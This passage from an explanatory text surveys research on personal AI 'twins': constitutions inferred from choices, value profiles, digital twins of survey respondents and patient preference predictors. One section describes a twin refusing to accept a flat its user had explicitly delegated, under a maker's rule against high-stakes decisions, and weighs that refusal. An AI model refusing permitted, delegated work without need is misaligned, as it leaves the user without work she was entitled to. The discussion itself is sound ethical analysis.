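Findeis and colleagues also made constitutions for two anonymous users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. They picked users whose preferences differed and generated three principles for each, repeating the process six times. The table shows the average agreement.

| Judgments to reproduce | No constitution | Own constitution | Other user's constitution |
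|---|---|---|---|
| User A (12 judgments) | 83% | 93% | 83% |
| User B (9 judgments) | 89% | 94% | 80% |

Each constitution worked best for its own user, but the gains were small. Without a constitution, the model matched 10 of A's 12 judgments. With A's constitution, it matched 11 in five of the six runs and 12 in the other. For B, the model went from eight matches to nine in half the runs and did not improve in the rest.

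Findeis and colleagues also had no separate test set. They measured agreement on the same judgments that the program had chosen the principles to fit, so some improvement was likely even if the principles captured nothing lasting about the person. They accept this because they wanted to explain the existing judgments, not predict new ones.

The principles are another reason for doubt. The best constitution for A favoured responses that avoid anachronisms, leave out unrelated commentary on how people see exercise, and give context about the word "plagiarism". These read like notes on particular questions and would be little help with A's next question. They probably don't explain all 12 matches either. The model was instructed to choose at random when no rule applied, and random choices would usually have produced some mistakes. It may have used its own preferences instead.

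The 18 principles printed for the two users concern accuracy, clarity and style, such as whether a story ends abruptly, and none is about ethics. The case study shows that a program can write a personal constitution from very few choices, but it doesn't show that the constitution contains the person's values.

An unflattering constitution can still be worth reading. The best constitution for the majority choices began with "Select the response that includes redundant information." Few people would defend that as a principle. If Maya found it in her own constitution, she could delete it, and her twin would then match her past choices less closely but her endorsed values better. She shouldn't assume the principle was ever her reason for those choices, though, because Findeis and colleagues warn that quite different constitutions can fit the same choices equally well.

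### A list is not yet a decision rule

Suppose Maya's constitution has three principles: be honest, be kind and be brief. Her twin has to choose between a long, harsh, honest reply and a short, kind one that hides the problem. If the principles count equally, the twin should choose the kind reply, because it satisfies two of the three, but if honesty comes first, it should choose the honest one. The constitution doesn't specify how to weigh the principles, so the language model has to choose a method.

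In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of applying the same principles, a language model and a simple majority vote, using three datasets of people's choices and six language models. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time. On new comparisons, the language model matched people's choices 64.5% of the time and the majority vote 60.7%, where guessing would score 50%. Clifford and colleagues suspect that part of the language model's advantage comes from its own background preferences, which would mean the constitution explains less of its accuracy.

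When the researchers discarded weak principles early and rewrote borderline ones using examples of where they had failed, agreement between the two methods rose to 78%. The majority vote then did almost as well as the language model (64.6% against 65.5%). This is useful for a personal model because Maya can check a count of votes herself.

How a principle is interpreted also depends on the model. When two different models judged the same principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured roughly 73% of the time. When the researchers reran one model, its judgements matched those of its first run about 81% of the time. If a company replaces the language model behind Maya's twin, her constitution may therefore produce different decisions even if its wording stays the same. She should keep a few difficult cases and rerun them after every update.

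These datasets combine the choices of many people, so the figures could be better or worse for one person's constitution. Either way, the remedy is for Maya to write down which principle takes priority and when. "Be kind, but never by hiding a problem" leaves less for the model to decide than separate lines about kindness and honesty.

### Value profiles

A value profile describes what a person cares about in general, instead of listing rules for choosing between answers. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had one language model write a profile from some of a person's ratings, such as which comments they found offensive. A second model, trained on other people's ratings, then used the profile to predict the rest. The researchers measured how much of the useful information in the original ratings survived:

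information kept = (error with nothing − error with the profile) / (error with nothing − error with the ratings).

If the prediction error is 1.0 with no information about Maya, 0.8 with her old ratings and 0.85 with her profile, the profile keeps 0.15 / 0.2 = 75% of the information in those ratings. The best profiles kept more than 70% on all four large datasets, although in one the "raters" were abstract values rather than people.

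Maya would lose some accuracy by using a profile instead of her raw ratings, but she could correct the profile. The system's training is shared by everyone, and everything specific to her is in the profile's text. Changing that text also changes the predictions in a sensible way. Another language model, given two contrasting profiles and two sets of predictions, paired them correctly 80% to 96% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues had not yet asked people whether their profiles represented them, and they warn that a profile is only a guess at the values behind the ratings.

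Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, avoid that guess by asking people directly. In their November 2026 study, 959 Americans filled in a 57-item questionnaire based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values. The researchers chose 152 very different profiles and tested whether a language model's advice could reflect them in dilemmas where values conflict.

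Their method first selects the values that matter for the question. For each value v, it calculates

s(v) = u(v) × r(v),

where u(v) is how much more or less the person cares about v than about their other values, and r(v) is the value's relevance to the question (0, 0.5 or 1). The two values with the highest scores go into the prompt, along with up to two relevant values that the person cares little about.

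Suppose Maya asks whether to leave a secure job to join a friend's start-up.

| Value | Maya's priority | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | +0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Caring for people close to her | +0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Security | +0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Achievement | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |

The prompt would instruct the model to emphasise independence and caring, and to give achievement less weight. Security would fall just short of being included, although Maya cares about it.

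The researchers combined this prompt with two ways of altering the model. One, activation steering, adds a set of numbers associated with a value to the model's internal state while it writes. The other trains a small add-on for each value, using pairs of answers in which one expresses the value and the other doesn't. In the next table, the match is the rank correlation between the person's values and those expressed in the advice, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. Another language model rated the advice for values and for logic.

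| Method | Match with profile | Logic (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values plus activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values plus training | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic information was almost useless. A few relevant values worked better than the complete list, which suggests that a long constitution could be less effective than a short one chosen for the situation. Training helped further but lowered the logic score somewhat. Human readers marked the trained model's logic down less than the automatic judge did.

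The improvement may be hard for a reader to notice. When people rated the advice, the selected values scored 4.62 out of 6 with the targeted prompt and 4.44 without it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not repeat this test with the trained model, which had the best automatic score. Most of their results come from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so a current model might follow a profile better.

The method worked least well for people who put power, status, achievement or wealth first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's standard training biases it towards caring and cautious advice. If so, a personal model would represent kind people more faithfully than ambitious people, and would make ambitious people seem nicer than they are.

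They measured fidelity to the values people reported in a questionnaire, not to their choices, and they did not ask people whether they would have given the same advice. They also warn that advice that matches someone's values is likely to be more persuasive. A company with access to Maya's profile could use it to sell her things, so she has good reason to guard it as carefully as her messages.

### The value or the surface feature

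Maya's twin might learn from her choices that she likes short replies, when she actually likes blunt ones. The *Deep Value Benchmark* measures how often language models make this sort of mistake. In one example, someone always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments, and by coincidence they are all family doctors. An assistant should recommend any doctor who explains things well, but it would recommend family doctors if it learned the surface feature instead of the value.

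The test first links a value to a feature and then separates them. In the examples, a user might always prefer an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes informally or one that is fair and writes formally. Predicting the first means the model followed the value rather than the style. The score is the share of questions on which the model follows the value, so guessing would score 0.5.

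The nine models averaged 0.30, which means they followed the surface feature 70% of the time. Every model scored below 0.5. More examples barely changed the average, which was 0.31 with five and 0.30 with 40. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, and telling them to look for the underlying value raised it only to 0.33.

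In the benchmark's examples, the value and the feature predict the user's choices equally well, so the choices don't show which one the user cares about. A model that picks the feature has made a poor assumption about people, not a logical error, because people are more likely to care whether an assistant harms someone than whether it writes formally. The benchmark doesn't show how well people would do, because participants in its validation study learned the user's value before predicting a choice. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may make better assumptions.

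Inverse Constitutional AI would have the same problem. If every blunt reply that Maya chose was also short, "select the blunter reply" and "select the shorter reply" would have identical scores. But she could see both principles on the list and cross one out. A designer could also ask her to choose between a long, blunt reply and a short, evasive one, and would learn more from her answer than from another 40 examples in which the blunter reply is also the shorter one.

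The benchmark offers some indirect support for writing values down. Models that were told which values were at stake could identify which option expressed which value, but they had difficulty inferring values from choices. Maya can therefore help her twin considerably by naming what she cares about, as long as she is right about it.

### Rules that rank above the person's

A personal constitution is always subject to the rules of the private company that makes the language model. The company writes these rules and can revise them, whereas Exosoul's hard ethics comes from law and shared norms.

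OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates "root-level" rules, which users can't change, from defaults, which they can. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives an example of each. A hard limit should stop the model from helping a user make a bomb, but the model should generally agree to "roast" a user who asks for it, even though its default is to avoid abuse. Maya could therefore ask for a twin that is ruder than the standard model.

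Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also combines a few absolute limits, such as a ban on helping to create biological weapons, with defaults that businesses and users can adjust. Users can ask for harsh feedback, for example. But under the constitution, Claude should avoid even white lies. A twin built on Claude could be blunter with the junior designer than Maya is, but it should not tell him "Lovely start!" if it thinks his draft is weak. It is less clear whether the twin could draft that sentence for Maya to send him.

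Microsoft published a draft code for its models in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the code ranks first, followed by the policies of the "operator" (the business that offers the product) and then the user's instructions. Users can customise a model, but they can't override the code's "Absolute Constraints", on matters such as weapons and large-scale manipulation, or its "Human Control Requirements", which include accepting correction and shutdown. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if it can't finish it without breaking the code. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft, and planned to use a revised version from 2027.

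If Maya pastes her constitution into a chat, it has only the rank of a user's instructions, so both the company that makes the language model and the company that sells her the twin can overrule it. If the seller adds "be polite" and Maya adds "be blunt", the seller's instruction would take priority, even if the model's maker has no objection to bluntness.

### When Maya's principle conflicts with the maker's rule

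Suppose Maya is looking for a flat and is about to spend a week hiking without a phone signal. She tells her twin to accept any two-bedroom flat by the river for under £1,400 a month. Her constitution includes the principle "When I have delegated a decision, carry it out without asking me again." On the third day, a landlord offers her a suitable flat and wants an answer by midnight.

One of the tests that come with Microsoft's draft checks whether a model refuses to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). A year's lease could well count as such a decision, in which case a twin trained to pass the test would not accept the flat. It could ask the landlord for more time, but if he refused, Maya would lose the flat.

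The refusal is unfaithful to her by every measure. It contradicts her instruction and her stated principle, and we can suppose she would still endorse both after a long conversation about the risks. It is also an odd way to protect her autonomy, since she used it to delegate the decision.

There is still a good case for letting the maker's rule take priority. The twin can't verify that Maya wrote the instruction. Someone with her password could have added it, along with a fraudulent listing. The twin may also misread the offer, for example by overlooking a clause that makes her liable for repairs, and she can't easily undo a lease. The evidence on personal constitutions strengthens this case. If models combine principles unpredictably and often mistake a surface feature for a value, a fixed limit on serious decisions prevents some harm that no individual constitution can reliably prevent.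 It also protects people who deal with the twin but never agreed to Maya's principles.

The first objection is that Microsoft makes the rule, though Maya did not elect it and can't appeal against its decision. A rival company may draw the line elsewhere, so her twin's ethics would depend partly on which company she pays. The rules can also change. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses an earlier version of OpenAI's document, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that whoever controls the top level can change all the other rules. Maya's twin could therefore behave differently next year even if neither she nor her constitution had changed.

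The rule may not even prevent the outcome it targets. Maya could ask a programmer for a simple script that replies "I accept" to any listing that meets her three conditions. The script would check the lease less carefully than the language model would, so she might end up with less protection than if the model had been allowed to help.

The strongest reasons for the maker's rule are harm to other people and mistaken identity, and they don't justify overruling Maya in every case. No personal principle should allow the model to help with a weapon or a fraud, because others would be harmed. But when the main risk is to Maya, a default she can change is better than a fixed ban. The company could require her to confirm her identity, set a maximum rent and name a friend who can check the lease. She would then have a chance of getting the flat, with some protection against a forged instruction or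 a bad contract.

If the maker's rule takes priority, the twin should not present the refusal as Maya's own decision, just as Hall's duplicate should not suggest that he dislikes the revision app. The twin could tell the landlord that it can't accept a lease for her but that she wants a flat like this one, which gives him a reason to wait.

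## Language-model twins of survey respondents: do they share the person's values?

Even when no maker's rule applies, a language model playing Maya may give its own usual answer instead of hers. Researchers can check for this by asking many people, and models of those people, the same questions. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes the main public dataset for such tests.

The researchers surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds in early 2025. Each person spent almost two and a half hours on the survey and answered 500 questions. More than half of the questions were about personality. Others tested reasoning, asked people to divide money with a stranger, or repeated well-known experiments on biased judgment. People also gave their age, income, religion and politics. Several sets of questions concerned values, such as how much someone cares about the environment, but none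 asked people to write down the principles they live by.

To build a twin, a program writes one person's survey questions and answers into a language model's prompt and asks the model to reply to new questions as that person. The prompt contains plenty of evidence about the person's values but no explicit principles, because nobody has stated how, for example, generosity with money should affect a view on healthcare.

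Toubia and colleagues withheld the answers to 88 questions from the twins and scored the twins' predictions by how close they came, so a near miss on a rating scale still earned most of the marks. The twins scored 72%, while people who answered the same questions again a few weeks later scored 82% against their own earlier answers, which sets a ceiling like the one in the kidney studies. The twins therefore reached 88% of people's own consistency, but this overstates their accuracy because random answers would score 59%. The twins covered only a little over half the distance between guessing and the ceiling.

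The twins did much worse on some moral and political questions. About 45% of people supported more deportations, while 74% of twins opposed them. Another question was about whether to take a vaccine against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it, when the vaccine kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins.

### Nineteen new studies

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or trust an algorithm to hire staff. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model, with instructions to stay consistent with the person's earlier answers and to allow for human uncertainty and bias. The table compares these twins with simpler versions.

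| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Full survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also did. It was 0.197, which means a twin's answers account for only about 4% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was even lower on political questions and on questions where one answer looks more respectable than another.

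Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down. Part of the reason may be that two and a half hours of survey questions don't reveal enough about a person to predict what she will think about something new. When the researchers trained a conventional program on up to 650 people's real answers to each new question, using the same background information, its correlation stayed below 0.29.

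Peng and colleagues identify five distortions. The table gives an example of each that bears on moral or political judgment.

| Distortion | General finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes | People disagreed more than their twins about whether extra fees and surcharges are fair |
| Stereotyping | Twins' answers were closer to those of demographics-only twins than to the people's own | Conservatives were less keen than liberals on regulating fees, but the twins exaggerated liberals' support |
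| Representation bias | Twins were more accurate for richer and better-educated people | They were also more accurate for people with moderate political views |
| Ideological bias | Twins' average answers shifted in consistent directions | People disapproved of donors who gave to both political parties, while twins were more lenient and sometimes approved |
| Hyper-rationality | Twins knew more and reasoned better than people | Twins favoured trustworthy sources when choosing news to share, while people made no distinction |

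The twins' ideological shift mixed left- and right-leaning views. They were more willing than people to pay taxes for universal healthcare, but also more likely to agree that "people should take care of themselves". They were also less averse to the use of algorithms in hiring and less bothered by targeted advertising. Peng and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the text the model learned from and the developer's later training and instructions.

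A hyper-rational twin can also lose the person's moral view. Some people who refused the vaccine may have misjudged the odds, but others may believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Many philosophers defend this principle, and a twin that always picks the lower risk treats it as a mistake. Changing the language model does not help much. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) repeated the vaccine question with twins built on five other models, and between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused, depending on the model.

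The twins might not give the answers people would endorse on reflection, because their answers tend to converge and reflection would probably lead different people in different directions. But the studies can't rule out this defense of the twins, since nobody asked the participants whether they preferred their twins' answers.

### Averages, profiles and differences between people

A set of twins can look accurate and still not reflect how people differ from one another. Suppose Maya, Leo and Mr Hall rate how wrong three actions are, from 1 (fine) to 7 (very wrong). Each cell of this invented table gives the person's rating, then the twin's.

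| | Keeping a lost wallet | Breaking a promise | Telling a white lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya / her twin | 7 / 5 | 5 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| Leo / his twin | 4 / 6 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 |
| Mr Hall / his twin | 7 / 7 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 2 |
| **Average** | **6 / 6** | **4 / 4** | **2 / 2** |

The averages match exactly because the errors cancel out. Profile correlation, which compares a person's ratings with their twin's across all the questions, is also high, at least 0.95 for all three people. The twins are 78% accurate by Toubia and colleagues' measure.

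Yet the item-level correlation, which compares people with their twins on a single question, is zero for every action. Leo is the most lenient of the three people, but his twin rates every action more strictly than Maya's twin does. His profile correlation is perfect only because his twin puts the three actions in the same order as he does, with the same gaps between them. Most people would put them in that order, so a model given no information about Leo could do the same.

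Matching averages are enough for a researcher who wants to know what the public thinks. A twin that votes or decides for Maya must also match her answers to individual questions, because otherwise it may represent her no better than it represents someone else.

Impressive results often measure the easier kinds of agreement. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) discusses a study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. That shows the model could predict which acts people generally condemn, but not who condemns them more than others do. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) cites twins built from interviews, which reproduced people's survey answers 86% as consistently as the people themselves did. That project also reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues found, but Peng and colleagues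 point out that the project calculated its correlations across each person's questions, which makes them profile correlations.

Zhang and Ma evaluated the same twins at different levels, using six language models and the Twin-2K-500 data. Accuracy was between 68% and 72%, and profile correlations were medium to large. Item-level correlations were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers might produce.

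Zhang and Ma also varied the information given to the twins. When the twins predicted answers to a personality test, the survey answers most closely related to personality worked nearly as well as the whole survey, and demographics alone did worse.

Even a matching score may mean something different for a twin than for a person. Questions in a personality test vary in how closely they are linked to the trait they measure. Zhang and Ma found that this link differed significantly between twins and people for more than half of the questions, and was often stronger in the twins. If moral questionnaires behave the same way, a twin could have Maya's score for fairness and still apply fairness to cases where she would not.

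### Opinions in free text

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests models on written replies from social media, group chats and novels, rather than on survey answers, which reduce an opinion to a number. A model reads the history of a person or fictional character, then must pick their actual reply to a new message from four options. The benchmark covers six abilities, including memory, tone and "opinion consistency" (whether the reply fits the person's known views).

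Claude Sonnet 4 picked the right reply 76% of the time and GPT-5 71%. On a smaller set that people also attempted, the people's majority vote was right 66% of the time and GPT-5 60%. Writing a reply was harder than picking one. GPT-5 also served as the judge of its own written replies. Asked to choose the most fitting reply from one of these and three wrong ones, it chose the one it had written only 48.5% of the time. It rated its written replies 2.13 out of 5 on average for similarity to the real ones. Both models are now old.

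Opinion consistency was among the models' better abilities, which is encouraging for a twin that has to state Maya's views. However, the researchers chose the social-media examples partly for how clearly the person's history indicated the real reply. Maya would most need her twin's help with questions she has never written about, and her history may not indicate how she would answer them.

### Borrowing the links between answers

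Twins that misjudge individuals may still contain useful information about how answers go together. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SYN-DIGITS*, use this to correct a twin's prediction on a question that no real person has answered yet:

1. People answer a set of reference questions.
2. Their twins answer the reference questions and the new one.
3. A program learns from the twins how the reference answers predict the new answer.
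4. It applies that rule to each person's real reference answers.

Suppose that, among many twins, the rating for admitting a mistake to a client is about 1 + 0.8 × the rating for returning extra change. Maya's twin rates returning the change at 7, so the rule gives 1 + 5.6 = 6.6 for admitting the mistake. But Maya herself gave returning the change a 5, so the corrected prediction for her is 1 + 4 = 5. (The real program uses many reference questions and first puts the answers on a common scale.)

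In a test on film ratings, the twins' own predictions had an average correlation of 0.35 with people's real ratings. Adding the person's other ratings to the prompt raised the correlation to 0.41, and the best version of SYN-DIGITS reached 0.52. Both methods used the same human ratings, so extra data doesn't explain the improvement over the prompt. On Twin-2K-500 and the film data, the best version raised correlations by 11% to 417%, depending on how the researchers had built the twins. A gain of several hundred per cent can be small in absolute terms if the original correlation was close to zero.

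This method could help a model that only votes or ranks options, since those tasks need a number. It can't write Maya's e-mails or state her reasons. It also takes its links between opinions from the language model, so a correction learned from twins can replace one stereotype with another. If twins that support immigration also tend to support higher taxes, the program may predict Maya's view on one from her view on the other, even if she sees no connection.

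*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) proposes a method that would make such links easier to find by recording which earlier answers affected a prediction, for what kind of question, and in which direction. If Maya could see that her twin had inferred her view on taxes from her view on immigration, she could object to that inference.

### Correction or caricature

Writing Maya's principles into the prompt might stop her twin from drifting towards the language model's own views, but it might also turn the twin into a caricature that applies one principle to everything. Fixing either fault can make the other worse.

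Suppose people rate their support for redistributing income from 1 to 7, and v is how much more than average a person cares about equal treatment. The numbers here are invented:

- people's answers follow 4 + 0.3v,
- twins without stated values always answer 5,
- twins with stated values follow 5 + 0.9v.

The twins start at 5 instead of 4, which is drift, and their answers change by 0.9 instead of 0.3 per unit of v, which is caricature. If Leo cares less than average about equal treatment (v = −1), his own answer is 3.7, and stating his values moves his twin from 5 to 4.1, much closer to his answer. If Maya cares more than average (v = 1), her own answer is 4.3, and stating her values moves her twin from 5 to 5.9, further from hers. The item-level correlation rises because the twins now rank people correctly, but Maya's twin predicts her answer less accurately than before.

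In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) found signs of both faults in real data. They built 14,000 twins, each based on one respondent to the European Social Survey. Each prompt gave the person's country, circumstances and ratings of 21 values, such as following rules or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions that the real people had also answered, on subjects such as immigration, religion and trust.

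| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in answers linked to stated values (1 = all variation among people) | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Average item-level correlation with the person | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Average distance from people's mean answer (standard deviations) | – | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The top row shows evidence of caricature, since values accounted for more than four times as much variation in the twins' answers as in people's. Variance squares differences, so values moved the twins' answers roughly twice as far. On redistribution, the importance of equal treatment made up 67% of what the profile could predict about GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 14% of what it could predict about people's, for which country was a better predictor. A person can care deeply about equal treatment and still oppose redistribution because she thinks everyone should pay the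 same rate of tax.

The drift remained even though the prompt listed the person's values. Both models' answers were more favourable to redistribution than people's and less favourable to teaching children obedience. About 20% of people said they were not at all interested in politics, but the models gave that answer only 0.1% of the time.

The language models also gave the wrong weight to the information about a person's values. An ordinary statistical model trained on people's real answers achieved a correlation of 0.44 using the same facts and values, so the information was useful.

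The wording of the prompt may have contributed, since it described each person as a "consumer" and always put the values immediately before the question. Suchecki and Florès did not test other arrangements. The study also does not show what the twins would have answered without any values. In a smaller experiment, the researchers withheld the three most influential facts for each question, which removed about half of the variation linked to the profile. But those facts included country, income and education as well as values, so the result does not isolate the effect of values.

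Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that a model's advice matched a person's values better when the model was given those values, and they found the same when they repeated the test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The rank correlation between the values in the advice and the person's own rose from 0.06 with no personal information to 0.21 with the full profile and 0.35 with only the relevant values. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so advice that exaggerated the person's values could still score well. A second measure, which also reflects how strongly the advice expresses each value, improved too. Neither measure shows whether the person would have given that advice.

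Studies of moral dilemmas leave the same gap. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) gave language models invented identities and asked them to judge moral conflicts. Political ideology and personality affected the judgments most. Conservative characters put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal ones on care and fairness. These differences follow familiar stereotypes, but the characters had no real counterparts, so we can't tell whether the models exaggerated the differences. Dickerson and colleagues' kidney experiments used real people, but gave the models those people's past choices rather than their principles.

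None of these experiments isolates the effect of giving a twin the person's stated principles. A suitable test would ask people to judge a set of moral dilemmas and write down their principles, then build three twins of each person. The first would have only the person's earlier answers, the second would have those answers and the person's principles, and the third would have the answers and a stranger's principles. If a person's own principles helped no more than a stranger's, their content would not explain any improvement. Researchers could detect caricature by checking whether each principle affected the twins' judgments more than the people's. They could then show people their own answers and a twin's, without labels, and ask which they would stand by.

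Until someone runs such a test, Maya should write down both her principles and their limits. If she writes only "I care about equal treatment", the twin may infer her views on tax from it. She could reduce that risk by writing "I care about equal treatment at work, but you can't infer how I vote from that".

She can check the result by giving the same dilemmas to her twin, to Leo's twin and to the language model with no personal information. If all three give the same answers where she and Leo disagree, her principles are not having the effect she intended.

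## Speaking for a patient: past, present and endorsed values

Maya can compare her twin's answers with her own only while she can still answer. If she becomes too ill to do so, other people have to decide for her, and a model that advises them needs a principle for what counts as a good decision.

Medical ethics and law offer two standards for a proxy, someone who makes decisions on a patient's behalf. Substituted judgment means deciding as the patient would have, and the best-interests standard means choosing whatever is best for the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* bases the first on respect for autonomy and the second on beneficence. It also gives the usual order of priority: the proxy follows an advance directive (instructions the patient left while competent) if there is one, otherwise uses substituted judgment, and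 turns to best interests only when too little is known about the patient's wishes and values.

A programmer could write that order as three logical rules, but the last two call for different models. Substituted judgment needs a personal model because it has to reproduce the patient's unusual values. Best interests traditionally means what a "reasonable" person would want, such as comfort and recovery, so one model could serve everyone. The difference shrinks when proxies take best interests seriously, since a good decision for a child who loves painting would consider whether she could still paint. But the best-interests standard also lets a proxy overrule a value if following it would ruin everything else the patient cares about.

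### A predictor trained on one patient

Earp and colleagues begin their proposal for a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman. Her heart stopped, and the lack of oxygen severely injured her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

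An older proposal, by Annette Rid and David Wendler, would predict a patient's wishes from data about other people. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they suggested large surveys that record people's age, religion, education, attitudes and treatment preferences in hypothetical cases. If most young women with S's background would refuse tube feeding, the prediction would be that S probably would too. Critics object that this ignores S's own reasons. It would also tend to be wrong about people who differ from their group.

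The P4 would instead be a language model fine-tuned on material about S herself. This might include:

- her e-mails, blog posts and past treatment decisions,
- transcripts of her conversations with doctors,
- her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments,
- her choices in games that make players trade one value against another,
- her relatives' answers to questions about her, collected after she lost capacity.

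Developers could also start from a model trained on population surveys, which would combine the two proposals.

The P4 would predict which treatment S would want and how she would want the decision made, for example how much say her family should have. It would also estimate how certain she would be and which of these preferences mattered more to her. A patient might care more about sparing her husband the choice than about which treatment she receives.

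Developers could give medical answers more influence than shopping history by training the model on them more often. People could inspect that setting, but not what the model had inferred about S. S's own principles would therefore remain implicit in the P4, even though doctors would use it under an explicit principle, that they should do what S would have chosen.

Some critics say that a program can't respect a patient's autonomy if it doesn't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't demand this of relatives. A husband who accurately reports what his wife told him last month has done his job even if he never understood why she felt that way. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to their critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) add that a P4 could cite evidence, such as an old e-mail in which a man says he would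 never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke. A family could look up that e-mail and judge it for themselves, which is safer than relying on the model's account of its own reasoning.

Some patients will leave much less evidence of their wishes than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often say little about the preferences of marginalised patients. The title of *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* suggests a broader worry, that a patient who wrote clearly about her wishes hardly needs a prediction, while a model has nothing to learn from if she wrote nothing. Many people fall between these cases, with relevant remarks scattered over twenty years of messages. For them, a program that found those remarks might be nearly as useful as one that predicted a choice.

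### Relatives as the benchmark

A predictor doesn't have to be very accurate to match a patient's family. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which surrogates misjudged patients' preferences about a third of the time. Earp and colleagues report that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is right. Both findings can be true because easy cases raise surrogates' average accuracy.

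Nobody had completed and formally tested a P4 by April 2026. The closest test is the Technical University of Munich's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used conventional machine learning on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The researchers trained three models to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. One used demographic data, another used the kind of data found in health records, and the third added information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

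That is a success against the right benchmark, and one of the researchers, Georg Starke, had earlier criticized the P4. It is still far from S. The test covered one treatment, and Technical University of Munich's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* notes that the participants were over 50. Accuracy also depends on how common each answer is. If 65% of people wanted CPR, a program that always predicted yes would be 65% accurate.

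A survey answer also can't show what someone would choose when the situation arises. Earp and colleagues concede in their reply that nobody can check a prediction with a patient who has lost capacity, and that illness may have changed a patient who recovers. They propose testing predictors on healthy people's answers to hypothetical cases, and on people close to losing capacity, whose recent answers can be compared with predictions from older data. But even recent answers may change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, though much more slowly than the day-to-day wavering in the kidney studies.

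With accuracy near 70%, the doctors also need a rule for acting on an uncertain prediction. Let p be the probability that S would refuse feeding, and suppose that wrongly letting her die is three times as bad as wrongly keeping her alive. Stopping has an expected cost of 3(1 − p) and continuing has an expected cost of p, so stopping is better only if

3(1 − p) < p, which means p > 0.75.

If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5. With a prediction of 70%, S's life would therefore end under one weighting and be prolonged under the other. The weighting is an ethical principle, and under substituted judgment it should be S's own. People could say in a P4 questionnaire which mistake they fear more.

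### Training a proxy for resuscitation

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) let people try out a proxy while they could still object to it. The four workshops in Singapore included 15 people aged 41 to 68, most of whom had been seriously ill or been close to someone who was. Six could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

Each participant set up an agent called ACPAgent. They chose the daily activities and goals of care that mattered to them, such as avoiding suffering or not being a burden, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios and decided whether they would want CPR in each. The scenarios described having a treatable illness, having an incurable cancer with a year or two to live, being bedbound after chemotherapy, depending on costly nursing care, and being weeks from death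 while relatives disagreed.

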